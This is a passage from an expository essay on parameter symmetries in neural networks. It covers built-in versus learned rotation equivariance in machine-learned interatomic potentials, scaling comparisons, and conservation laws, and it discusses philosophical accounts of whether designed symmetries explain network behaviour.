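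With Adam, the shape eventually changed even at a low learning rate. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rising sharpness, which lowers the threshold 1/K. In their measurements, the shape began to change once 1/K was small enough. Since separate points have no surface, they counted two points as connected if they were less than a quarter of the cloud's width apart. The counts depend partly on this cutoff, so they are a looser test than the theorem would allow. Yang and colleagues did not test the theory on large networks.

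### Many representations of one function

Separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, and Ziyin and colleagues think parameter symmetry may be the reason. They proved a result of this kind for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Suppose two such networks learn from differently transformed versions of the same data. If both reach the lowest possible loss and the random fluctuations of training have settled, every hidden layer in one network matches every hidden layer in the other, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale. An experiment with two six-layer networks on MNIST was consistent with this result.

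But these networks also have infinitely many equally good settings whose representations do not match. Symmetry allows all of these settings, and the randomness of training determines which ones the networks reach.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* examines how much the available settings can differ in networks with one hidden layer. Researchers often describe a representation by how similar the hidden units' responses are for different inputs. In the toy network from the first section, units A and B give 5 and 1 for the input (3, 1), and 1 and 3 for the input (1, 1). Plotted as arrows, these responses are about 60 degrees apart. Rescaling unit A by a factor of 10 keeps the network's outputs the same but changes the responses to (50, 1) and (10, 3). These are only about 16 degrees apart, so the two inputs look much more alike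 by this measure.

Wider networks can represent the same function in even more ways. An extra unit with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't affect the output, but it can dominate the measured similarities if its incoming weights are large. The paper proves that every symmetry it considers changes a representation by adding, duplicating or rescaling the responses of units, or by undoing these changes. As the network gets wider, the range of possible representations of a given function grows until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function.

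This limit can be extreme for ReLU networks. Suppose researchers compare a network's responses to ten pictures with recordings of brain activity for the same pictures. If the pictures each have more than ten pixels and no special relationship to one another, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing any output. So a close match between a network and a brain need not mean that they compute similar functions.

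This result makes it harder to argue that symmetry by itself produces simple or universal representations, but a further result explains how training could still produce them. It concerns the settings that compute a given function with the smallest sum of squared weights. In these settings, units that contribute nothing disappear, and each remaining unit's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. The paper proves that, under some further conditions, all these settings have the same representation, however wide the network is.

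Weight decay favours such settings, which supports the view that symmetry needs regularisation to shape representations. But the rule selects one representation for each function, not for each task. The paper's main example is the XOR task, in which a network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six solutions, each with two ReLU units, and these solutions fell into two families. Both families solved the task but computed different functions, and their representations were almost uncorrelated.

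## Networks built to share the symmetries of molecules and space

Engineers can also copy a symmetry from nature, for example by building a network whose energy predictions stay the same when a molecule rotates. Swapping and rescaling symmetries hold for any training data, but a symmetry copied from nature can be a wrong assumption, because the quantity the network predicts may not have it.

### Forces that turn with the molecule

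To simulate how atoms move, a computer needs the force on every atom at each small step in time. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so chemists train networks to imitate them. These networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, take each atom's element and position and predict the energy, the forces or both.

If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms must rotate with it. A network f that guarantees this is equivariant: for any rotation R and any atomic positions x,

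f(Rx) = R f(x).

One simple layer achieves this by using only distances and relative directions. If xᵢ is the position of atom i and rᵢⱼ is its distance from atom j, the layer computes

Fᵢ = Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ).

It multiplies each arrow from atom i to a neighbour by a number that depends on the arrow's length, then adds up the resulting arrows. Training determines the function φ that gives this number.

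Suppose an atom at the origin has neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 2), and that φ is 3 at distance 1 and 0.5 at distance 2. The force is 3·(1, 0) + 0.5·(0, 2) = (3, 1). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the neighbours to (0, 1) and (−2, 0), and the force becomes (0, 3) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 3), which is the old force after the same turn. This works for every rotation, because rotating the molecule rotates the arrow to each neighbour without changing its length. It also works for every φ, so the symmetry holds even with random weights before training. Shifting the whole molecule doesn't change the force, because the layer uses only differences between positions. Listing the neighbours in another order doesn't change it either.

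By contrast, a layer that applies ReLU to each coordinate of the arrows and adds up the results gives (1, 2) for the original neighbours and (0, 1) for the rotated ones. The second result should be the first one rotated, which is (−2, 1).

### Building the symmetry in or teaching it

An engineer who doesn't build the symmetry into a network can teach it through data augmentation, which means rotating each training example at random, together with its correct answer. The engineer can also do nothing special and hope that the data contain enough orientations. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* describes plentiful data combined with augmentation as the most common approach, though only on anecdotal evidence. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) surveys other methods, such as turning every molecule to a standard orientation before making a prediction.

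AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made the best-known switch between these approaches. AlphaFold 2, from 2021, had layers that took account of rotation, and AlphaFold 3, from 2024, relaxed this constraint. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and relied on augmentation instead. But AlphaFold 3 also generates structures by a different method and covers many molecules besides proteins, so comparing the two systems' accuracy can't isolate the effect of relaxing the constraint.

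Brehmer and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. Their networks had to predict where colliding rigid objects would be a moment later, given their positions at two earlier times. One network was a standard transformer and the other was an equivariant transformer with a similar layout. The results depended on how much data the networks had:

| How the network gets the symmetry | Little data, thousands of passes | Plentiful data, one pass |
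|---|---|---|
| Built in | Low error | Lowest error |
| Taught with rotated examples | About as low | About twice the lowest |
| Left to be learned | Much higher | About twice the lowest |

Augmentation made no difference in the right-hand column, where the network trained on each example only once. The equivariant network kept its twofold advantage across computing budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

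According to the curve that Brehmer and colleagues fitted, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. However, they counted operations rather than hours, and their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Networks with the same nominal operation count sometimes differed tenfold in training time, which would cancel most of the equivariant network's advantage.

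### Whether the advantage grows with scale

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) relates this issue to a long-running argument in artificial intelligence. One side holds that general methods given more computation eventually beat designs that rely on human knowledge. The other replies that the symmetries of physics are facts about the world, so there is no reason to make a network rediscover them.

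Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found strong support for building symmetry into networks. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the error was roughly proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computation.

| Network | Rotation symmetry built in | γ | Computation needed to halve the error |
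|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No | 0.14 | 130 times as much |
| EGNN, which uses arrows like those in the layer above | Yes | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles | Yes | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN, which uses more detailed directional features | Yes | 0.40 | 6 times |

The gap between the two networks stayed about the same in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment, but it widens with scale in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's. Training on rotated examples didn't close the gap. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reused 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation kept the plain network from overfitting but left γ at 0.14. Training on five extra rotated copies of each example also left γ unchanged, and it took six times as much computation.

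Symmetry can't account for most of this pattern, though. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have built-in rotation symmetry, but their γ values range from 0.17 to 0.40. Adding the symmetry, by moving from the plain network to EGNN, changes γ by only 0.03. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that γ rose when they let eSEN's internal features vary more finely with direction, which adds no symmetry. The change increases the amount of directional detail, although they call it a higher degree of equivariance. An equivariant design may be a good way to handle that detail, which is a different advantage from getting rotations right.

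### Unconstrained networks that match the best

If the advantage came mainly from something other than symmetry, a well-designed network without the constraint should be able to catch up. The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) has done so. It uses attention to pass information between the links that connect an atom to its neighbours, and it learns rotation symmetry from rotated examples.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, use a rough estimate to explain why a network can feasibly learn rotational symmetry from examples. They assume that predictions change noticeably when atoms move by about 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). An atom 4 Å from the centre of its surroundings can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 201 Å², so roughly 20,000 rotated copies cover the possibilities. Large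 data sets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, which helps. Teaching a network to ignore the order of 30 neighbours would take 30! copies, or about 10³². Even PET therefore has that symmetry built in, along with symmetry under shifts in position, and is unconstrained only with respect to rotations and reflections.

Bigi and colleagues compared PET with eSEN on several collections of molecules. The energy errors below are in thousandths of an electronvolt (eV) per atom, and the force errors in thousandths of an eV per ångström:

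| Test molecules | Energy error, eSEN | Energy error, PET | Force error, eSEN | Force error, PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the PubChem database | 0.15 | 0.09 | 4.21 | 3.53 |
| Pairs of linked amino acids | 0.07 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| Water | 0.15 | 0.13 | 2.50 | 3.05 |

PET had the lower energy error in all seven collections and the lower force error in five. It was trained for three times as many passes through the data, but it is faster, so Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two networks needed similar amounts of computation. A larger PET with 730 million weights scored 0.924 out of 1 at picking out stable materials, close to eSEN's 0.925. For that test they averaged PET's predictions over many rotations, which significantly affected only the shapes of the relaxed crystals.

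*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) reports a similar trend for another attention-based network. Built-in encodings of distances and angles helped small versions, but the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed as the network and the data grew.

These results are compatible with those of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who left out transformers because they found them unstable to train at scale. Their only unconstrained network was therefore a simple one, and it got worse as they made it deeper. Their measurements show that this network scales badly, but don't show that unconstrained networks in general do.

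### The symmetry error that remains

A network that has learned a symmetry from examples follows it only approximately. Researchers measure the remaining error by rotating the input in many ways, turning each prediction back, and calculating how much the results vary. Domina, Abbott and colleagues applied this method to PET in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026). The median ratio of this symmetry error to the network's total error was 10% for energies and 31% for forces the network predicted directly.

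Removing the symmetry error would reduce the total error by less than the symmetry error's share of it. Over all orientations, the mean squared error is the variance of the predictions between orientations plus the squared error of the average prediction. If the symmetry error is 31% of the total, removing it leaves √(1 − 0.31²), or about 95%, of the error.

The symmetry error also tends to shrink as networks grow. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET to predict molecular dipoles, electron densities and other quantities that change with orientation. Larger versions had both lower total error and lower symmetry error.

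But a small symmetry error can change the kind of result a calculation gives. In one crystal form of titanium, symmetry makes the forces on each atom cancel, although the arrangement is unstable at low temperatures. An equivariant network predicts exactly zero force, so a search for a lower-energy structure leaves the atoms where they are. Bigi and colleagues found that PET's slight errors moved the atoms out of this arrangement and let the crystal relax into a more stable form. The errors were useful here, but they can also make software misidentify a crystal's symmetry. When the team relaxed 256,963 crystals with PET, 70% kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å, and 88% did to within 0.1 Å. With directly predicted forces, the figures were 16% and 81%.

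### Whether simulations conserve energy and angular momentum

Equivariance alone does not ensure that a simulation obeys the right conservation laws. Suppose a network predicts that the hydrogen atom in a hydrogen chloride molecule feels a force of 2 units towards the chlorine, while the chlorine feels 1 unit towards the hydrogen. The network is equivariant as long as these forces rotate with the molecule. But the forces don't cancel, so the simulated molecule would keep speeding up, gaining momentum and energy from nothing. In a bent molecule, unbalanced forces could also set it spinning.

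The remedy is to predict only the energy E and calculate each force as the slope of E with its sign reversed. The forces then conserve energy, apart from small errors due to the finite time steps. Momentum is conserved too if shifting the molecule leaves E unchanged, by the argument used for the two carts. Rotation gives angular momentum in the same way. In a plane, turning the molecule through a tiny angle ε moves an atom at (x, y) by ε(−y, x). If this leaves E unchanged, then, adding over all the atoms,

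Σ(x·F_y − y·F_x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the total torque, the rate at which angular momentum changes. PET has shift symmetry but only approximate rotation symmetry. When it derives forces from an energy, it therefore conserves energy and momentum but lets angular momentum drift slightly.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, ran fourteen tests, each scored from 0 to 1, on 64 trained networks. The tests check, among other things, rotation symmetry, mirror symmetry, and whether the force along a stretched bond matches the slope of the energy.

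| Network | Rotation | Mirror | Force matches energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (large), equivariant | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM, equivariant | 0.919 | 0.148 | 0.990 |
| eSEN-sm-direct, equivariant with direct forces | 0.932 | Not tested | 0.006 |
| PET-OAM-XL, unconstrained | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.997 |
| ORB-v3, unconstrained with direct forces | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.208 |

The third and fourth rows show that rotation symmetry and energy conservation come from separate design choices. The direct version of eSEN respects rotation but its forces don't match its energy, while PET has forces that match its energy but doesn't respect rotation.

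PET's rotation score of zero can result from a small error. The score is e^(−d/0.001), where d is the sum of the energy error in eV and the force error in eV per ångström. A combined error of 0.001 gives 0.37, and anything above about 0.008 appears as 0.000. The mirror scores are low because many equivariant networks build in rotations but not reflections, to save computation. Averaging over each structure and its mirror image restores the missing symmetry but doubles the computation.

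Hänseroth and Dreßler cite simulations that steadily gained or lost energy when run with networks that predict forces directly. In another comparison, the centre of mass drifted about a million times more with such networks than with energy-based ones. None of the fourteen tests measures angular momentum, so the size of its drift has to be inferred from the rotation error. Direct forces remain popular because they are two to three times faster to compute. Bigi and colleagues recommend using them to begin training, or for most steps of a simulation, with regular corrections from energy-based forces. They also describe rotating the structure at random before each prediction so that orientation errors don't build up in long simulations.

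### When the built-in symmetry is false

The motion of falling objects is symmetric under rotation only if the direction of gravity rotates too, so Brehmer and colleagues treated that direction as part of the input. Suppose an engineer leaves it out and asks an equivariant network for the acceleration of a round ball at rest. Rotating the ball about its centre doesn't change the input, so the predicted acceleration must also stay the same under every rotation, which is possible only if it is zero. The ball actually accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, and training cannot reduce the error. An unconstrained network would soon learn from the examples which way things fall.

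Physicists in 1956 could have made a similar mistake by building mirror symmetry into a network. The network would have had to predict that cobalt-60 nuclei emit as many electrons along their spin as against it, no matter how many of Wu's measurements it trained on.

An experiment by Domina and colleagues illustrates this limitation. They trained PET to predict Q, a measure of a molecule's handedness that has opposite values for a molecule and its mirror image. Their data were 1,000 slightly distorted copies of a small molecule with four different atoms around a carbon. For about 120 passes through the data, PET's internal features contained almost nothing that changes sign under reflection, and the error hardly changed. Then such features appeared, and the error fell steeply. A network with built-in mirror invariance could never have made this improvement, because it would have to give both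 forms of the molecule the same Q. Mirror invariance is correct for the same molecule's energy, so the right design depends on the quantity being predicted as well as the system.

Building in a symmetry can also help a network generalise when the training data lacks that symmetry. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a network that learns to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. The network is equivariant to changes of scale, so it can't learn that the training distributions have a typical size. On one family of banana-shaped distributions, a version without this constraint scored 4–6% better on three of four measures and 2% worse on the fourth. The constrained version generalised better to altered distributions, probably because the sizes that the other version had learned no longer applied.

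A network can have the correct symmetry and still fail because it captures too little directional detail. If an atom has six neighbours at equal distances (left, right, front, back, above and below), the arrows to them add up to zero, so a layer that keeps only this sum gives the same output as if there were no neighbours. Equivariant networks can use finer directional patterns, but the computation needed grows quickly, so engineers cut them off at some level of detail. Abbott and colleagues studied the effect in gold crystals, whose atoms have surroundings with nearly this symmetry. They fitted MACE networks to the electronic structure of one crystal sample and tested them on 99 others. The networks predicted patterns up to their cut-off well, but because of the cut-off, they often did no better on finer patterns than predicting zero.

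### Whether fitting the theory gives better warrant

Scientists often learn about a system by reasoning about a model of it, which is easiest when each part of the model stands for something in the system. In a model of two carts joined by a spring, the stiffness parameter has a clear physical meaning, but a single weight in a large neural network usually doesn't. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, the philosopher Kieval argues that a well-chosen architecture can partly make up for this. If engineers use background theory to restrict what a network can learn, they have some reason to think that it has learned real structure in the system. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization".

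The main example is AlphaFold 2, whose layers push the estimated distances between amino acids toward satisfying the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Any real arrangement of points obeys this rule, so a network that follows it is less likely to have learned an accidental pattern. Kieval considers the resulting warrant provisional, and holds that a generic architecture gives weaker warrant even if its predictions are accurate.

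The argument concerns more than accuracy, so the success of PET and AlphaFold 3 doesn't refute it. But their success does show that architecture isn't the only way to give a network background theory. An engineer who rotates the training examples uses the same knowledge of physics as one who builds equivariant layers. Researchers can then measure how well the network learned the symmetry, which is more direct evidence than a suitable design. PET's architecture isn't generic either, since it ignores the order of the atoms and uses relative positions.

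Kieval's view is strongest for inputs unlike the training data. The layer that adds up arrows is equivariant for every molecule, including untested ones, whereas a learned symmetry may fail on unfamiliar cases. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that networks were less equivariant on new data than on training data. Domina and colleagues saw something similar in a network that classifies particle tracks in a neutrino detector. Rotating an event changed the classification mainly in small details where the network was already unreliable.

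But building a symmetry into a network guarantees only the properties that follow from that symmetry. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a MACE network on 572 structures of molybdenum disulfide, using three methods. Leaving all the weights free gave the lowest force error on test structures and preserved the network's exact rotation and mirror symmetry. When this version was used to simulate a sulfur crystal, however, the temperature rose from 300 to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The original network and the other two fine-tuned versions completed all 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning all the weights had damaged parts of the energy function that neither the symmetry nor the small data set constrained.

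In *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, Ananth and Yue (2026) prove that such failures are possible in principle. Under certain assumptions, a network can respect the symmetries, treat distant atoms independently and have a tiny error per atom, yet produce long simulations that spend nearly all their time in the wrong arrangements of atoms once the system is large enough. This worst case doesn't imply that any particular network behaves this way. The Lennard-Jones potential, a textbook formula for the energy of two atoms at a given distance, is a simpler example. It describes most real materials poorly, but it scored 0.99 overall in Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests, higher than any of the 64 networks, because it has the right symmetries and conserves energy.

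Background theory can also help by letting a network learn more. Domina and colleagues trained PET on the finest directional patterns in the electron density of molecules, and after 2,000 passes it still predicted almost all zeros. They then replaced its plain vector inputs with spherical harmonics, functions that describe how a quantity varies with direction. With sufficiently detailed harmonics, the same network learned the patterns. This change used knowledge of the target, as Kieval recommends, but it removed a limitation rather than adding a constraint. Kieval's argument would cover this case if it applied to all theoretically motivated design, not only to constraints.

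## Whether being chosen by a designer weakens an explanation

Physics supports a symmetry copied from nature, which is why Kieval thinks it gives scientists better grounds for trusting a network. Swapping and rescaling result from an engineer's choices and lack that support. Critics could object that these symmetries hold by construction, so no experiment can refute them, and that they cover only the networks that have them. Critics could also object that engineers already know the equations of training, so they don't need symmetries to find them.

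### What an experiment could refute

Wu's cobalt experiment showed that the weak interaction lacks mirror symmetry, but no experiment could show that a ReLU network lacks rescaling symmetry. If rescaling noticeably changed the output, an engineer would look for a bug in the program.

Predictions that use a designed symmetry can still fail. The formula for the turning rate of normalised weights assumes scale invariance and a balance between growth and weight decay, and its predictions were too high after Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate. Similarly, if exact permutation symmetry causes the barrier between separately trained networks, removing the symmetry should remove the barrier. The barrier remained when Bürgin and colleagues removed the symmetry, which is evidence against that explanation.

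When such a prediction succeeds, it supports the other assumptions, such as the balance, but not the symmetry, which was already certain. The discovery of the omega-minus, by contrast, was evidence for SU(3) itself. Certainty about the symmetry is useful when a prediction fails. Wan and colleagues knew that scale invariance still held, so they could look for the fault in the balance.

Physicists also rely on statements that no experiment could refute, such as Noether's theorem. Their experiments test whether a real system meets the theorem's conditions. An engineer can guarantee some of these conditions in advance.

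### Known equations and unknown outcomes

Einstein used a symmetry to rule out candidate laws before he knew the right one. Researchers don't need to do this for a neural network, because deep learning "directly exposes its 'equations of motion'", as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They point out that researchers can inspect the architecture, data, loss and learning rule, and can record every weight and gradient during training.

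The objection therefore holds for one of the four roles that symmetries have in physics. It does not affect the others, because someone can know the equations without knowing what follows from them. Newton's laws determine a comet's orbit, but conservation of angular momentum still explains why the comet speeds up as it approaches the sun.

Simon and colleagues think the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity. The equations are nonlinear, they link a vast number of weights, and nobody has a simple description of real training data. Parameter symmetries help with the last problem because a theorist can use them without knowing anything about the data. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would make quantitative, testable predictions about broad features of training. One such prediction is the rate at which normalised weights turn.

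The same independence from the data limits what a parameter symmetry can explain. If the labels on a set of photographs are shuffled at random, a large network can memorise them, but it learns nothing that helps it label new photographs. It has the same parameter symmetries as a network trained on the correct labels. The difference between the two results comes from the data, so the symmetries can't explain it.

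### Explaining by saying what would change

The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. The ideal gas law explains the pressure in a sealed container because it also gives the pressure at other temperatures. Some true generalisations fail this test. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, since men don't become pregnant without them either.

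A symmetry can be irrelevant in the same way. Bürgin and colleagues' networks still performed badly when averaged, even without exact permutation symmetry, so the exact symmetry does not explain the barrier, even though every statement about the symmetry is true.

Woodward uses the term "intervention" for a change that can test an explanation. An intervention must change the suspected cause without affecting the outcome by any other route or coinciding with other causes of it. Lim and colleagues' fixed weights did not fully meet this standard, because they removed the symmetry but also gave each pair of networks large weights in common.

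Designed symmetries suit this account well because engineers can remove them. An engineer can copy a network's starting weights, keep the training examples in the same order, and train one copy with ReLU and the other with GELU. Such a comparison is impossible in a drug trial, where nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

This has a limit, because Woodward requires that the thing changed by an intervention remain the same individual. It makes little sense to speak of turning a raven into a trout. Changing a network's activation function leaves its list of weights intact, so we are comparing two versions of one network. A convolutional network and a transformer have no matching weights, so comparing them is more like comparing two species.

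By contrast, nobody can remove shift symmetry from the laws of nature, although attaching a pair of carts to a wall with a spring removes it from the carts. Woodward treats symmetries in fundamental physics mainly as a requirement that fundamental laws still hold after a system moves, turns or changes to another uniform speed. Woodward's account covers only causal explanation, so it leaves open whether natural symmetries explain in some other way. Within that account, though, a symmetry is easier to use in an explanation if it can be removed.

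### Which way the dependence runs

Brown objected that symmetries and conservation laws in physics can each be derived from the other. In neural networks, engineers can vary the symmetries and the conservation laws separately and see which depends on the other.

| Activation function | Training | Exact rescaling symmetry | w² − a² conserved on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Gradient flow | Yes | Yes |
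| Leaky ReLU | Gradient flow | Yes | Yes |
| GELU | Gradient flow | No | No |
| ReLU | Adam | Yes | No |

The conservation law depends on both the symmetry and the learning rule, while the symmetry does not depend on the learning rule at all.

Someone who shares Brown's view could reply that the activation function is the common source, and that the symmetry merely summarises one of its properties. Leaky ReLU, in the second row of the table, provides a partial answer. It multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, such as 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero. This keeps units active that ReLU would silence, but the rescaling symmetry and the conserved quantity are the same. Squaring is smooth and also gives a conserved quantity, so smoothness isn't what matters either. The symmetry identifies which property of the activation function makes the difference.

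Woodward also grades explanations by how many changes they can withstand, using an example that the economist Trygve Haavelmo published in 1944. A driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road could find an accurate rule connecting the position of the gas pedal to the car's top speed. The rule explains the speed to some extent, because pressing the pedal changes the speed. But it fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic adjusts the engine. The principles of engineering hold through all these changes, so they give a deeper explanation.

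"ReLU networks conserve w² − a²" is a better rule than the driver's because it holds for any data, width or starting weights. It still fails when the activation function changes, but a deeper rule covers that change too. If multiplying a unit's sum by any positive c multiplies the unit's value by cᵏ, then gradient flow conserves w² − ka². This gives w² − a² for ReLU, where k is 1, and w² − 2a² for squaring, where k is 2. No k works for GELU, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

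### Lange's test at two levels

Lange would distinguish accidents from laws more sharply. *Laws and meta-laws of nature* uses a similar rule, connecting the gas pedal to the car's acceleration, as an example of an accident. The rule might have failed if the engine had had six cylinders instead of four. Adding a description of the engine to the rule doesn't help much, because the engine would have been different if the factory had been different, and so on without end. The laws of nature, by contrast, form a set that would still have held under any supposition consistent with the whole set.

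Lange distinguishes a constraint from a by-product by asking whether the symmetry would still have held if the force laws had been different. A network's loss is analogous to a force law because its gradient drives changes in the weights during training, and the loss depends on the data. We can therefore ask whether a network's symmetry would still have held with different data, and then whether it would have held with a different architecture.

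Permutation symmetry passes the test for data. If an engineer replaces photographs with recordings of speech, the loss becomes a different function of the weights, but swapping two hidden units still leaves it unchanged. The two losses don't share this symmetry by coincidence, since no data set could have produced a loss without it. Data-dependent symmetries fail the test because they preserve the loss only for particular training examples.

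Permutation symmetry fails the test for architecture. It survives many redesigns, including the change from ReLU to GELU, but it disappears if each unit has different fixed weights. Nothing requires an architecture to have this symmetry, so at this level it is a by-product of design.

The two results need different kinds of evidence, because a by-product in some cases is no reason to expect the same result in new ones. Lange compares this to a street where all the other families happen to have two children, which is no evidence about the family on the corner. Engineers have a proof of permutation symmetry, so they don't need evidence that it will hold on new data. But finding rescaling symmetry in a thousand ReLU networks gives them no reason to expect it with a new activation function, and someone has to work through the algebra again, as with GELU.

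A natural symmetry that governs the laws, or meta-law, would pass both tests, since it would have held even if the basic equations of motion had been different. It would then have an advantage over designed symmetries, but it is uncertain whether any natural symmetry has this status. Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels argue that physics supports meta-laws less clearly than philosophers usually suggest.

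### Mathematical explanations and the machines that run them

Any layer that applies the same activation function to each unit separately and leaves all the weights free has permutation symmetry. This statement passes the test at both levels because it is a theorem, so it would hold whatever anyone built. Lange thinks that mathematical truths are more strongly necessary than laws of nature, and that they can explain events. For example, a mother keeps failing to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3.

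A mother can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 isn't divisible by three. This explanation would be just as good if she had chosen to buy exactly 23. Similarly, if two hidden units start with identical weights, gradient descent can never make them different. The engineer chose the starting weights and the architecture, but the impossibility follows from the symmetry.

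Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that explanations of trained networks are generally mathematical rather than causal. A network is software, an abstract specification that many different computers can run. We can still ask what would have happened with other inputs, data or architectures, which means much of Woodward's account still applies if we remove the word "cause". *General Interventionist Theory* similarly extends the account to mathematics.

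This view weakens the complaint about refutation, because nobody expects an experiment to refute a mathematical explanation. But it creates a problem about direction, since equations can be read in either direction. Buijsman finds a direction in the order in which a program runs, because earlier steps can affect later ones but not the reverse.

Explanations that appeal to a general constraint have no such order. One of Buijsman's examples is a theorem about fairness. If a disease is more common among women than men, no test for it can meet three common standards of fairness at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why engineers who satisfy one standard keep violating another, but it isn't a step in any program. Buijsman concludes that different mathematical explanations probably get their direction from different sources. For the conservation of w² − a², one source could be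 the experiments in the table above, which change the learning rule and the activation function separately.

Buijsman notes that a particular computer gives the same answers as the abstract network as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. But even a working computer rounds its numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding them in reverse order gives 0.6. Swapping hidden units can change the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the output. Permutation symmetry is therefore only approximate on a real computer, with a very small error whose size has to be measured.

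### A gauge symmetry built from cold atoms

Physicists build approximate symmetries too. In electromagnetism, gauge symmetry goes together with Gauss's law, which relates the electric charge at a place to the field around it. In *Observation of gauge invariance in a 71-site Bose-Hubbard quantum simulator*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) made rubidium atoms obey a simplified version of this law.

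Laser light held the atoms in isolated rows of 71 sites. An atom on an even-numbered site represented a charged particle, and the atoms on odd-numbered sites represented the electric field between particles. The simplified Gauss's law allows only three arrangements of an even site and its two neighbours: 0-1-0, 2-0-0 and 0-0-2, where each digit is the number of atoms on a site. In all three, the number of atoms on the middle site plus half the total on the two outer sites equals 1.

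Rubidium atoms have no general tendency to follow this rule, so the researchers tuned the energies to enforce it. An atom that moves from an even site to an odd one loses an energy δ, and two atoms on the same site repel each other with an energy U. The researchers made U about twice δ. If two atoms move together into the odd site between them, they lose 2δ and gain U, so their total energy hardly changes. An atom that moved alone would have to get rid of the energy δ, which it can't easily do. Atoms therefore move in pairs, and a pair's move into the odd site represents a particle and an antiparticle annihilating each other.

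Yang and colleagues note that Gauss's law is fundamental in the theory of electromagnetism but only approximate in engineered systems like theirs, so they measured how well it held. They changed the energies gradually over 120 milliseconds, and about 80% of the atoms left the even sites. They identified the arrangements by letting atoms hop between neighbouring sites, because a lone atom beside an empty site hops back and forth about ten times as fast as atoms in certain other arrangements. The combined probability of the three arrangements that Gauss's law allows stayed close to 1 throughout, and the measured violation agreed with a calculation for the atoms themselves.

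Designers chose this symmetry, and it could have failed, but it still explains why the atoms leave the even sites in pairs, since single moves would break the rule. A deeper explanation uses the energies δ and U, and also gives the size of the violations. In a natural crystal with the same energies, the particles would follow the same rule for the same reason, though nobody designed it.

The explanation a designed symmetry gives is limited because the symmetry depends on particular conditions, and natural symmetries can share this limitation. Nobody chose SU(3) flavour symmetry or baryon number symmetry, but both depend on which particles exist and what they are like. Both have explained or predicted important facts without being fundamental. Being chosen by a designer is therefore separate from not being fundamental, and only the second affects how deep an explanation goes.

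### Symmetries that physicists stipulate

Physicists also choose symmetries when they construct theories. López calls local gauge symmetry, the freedom to shift an electron's phase differently at each place and time, a stipulated symmetry. Physicists required any acceptable theory to have it, rather than deriving it from established laws. They did so partly because they wanted the theory to fit the spirit of relativity. The resulting theories have been extremely successful, so a chosen symmetry can be important in good science.

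López doubts a further inference, from the symmetry of a theory to the basic structure of the world. Wigner assumed that the laws are the same everywhere, which presupposes that space is uniform. A philosopher who later infers from the laws that space is uniform is therefore only recovering what Wigner presupposed.

The same circular reasoning is possible with networks. Suppose a chemist finds that an equivariant network predicts the same energy for a molecule in every orientation. This isn't evidence that the real energy is independent of orientation, because the network could not have predicted anything else. López separates the question of whether the world has some feature from the question of how a theory could be built to have it. Equivariant layers are an answer to the second kind of question.

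When physicists stipulate a symmetry, they restrict only their theory, and experiments can show that nature lacks the symmetry, as they did with mirror symmetry. An engineer who gives a network rescaling symmetry restricts the network itself, so the network has the symmetry. We can therefore use it to reason about the network with more confidence than physicists have about nature, but we can't use it to learn about anything outside the network.

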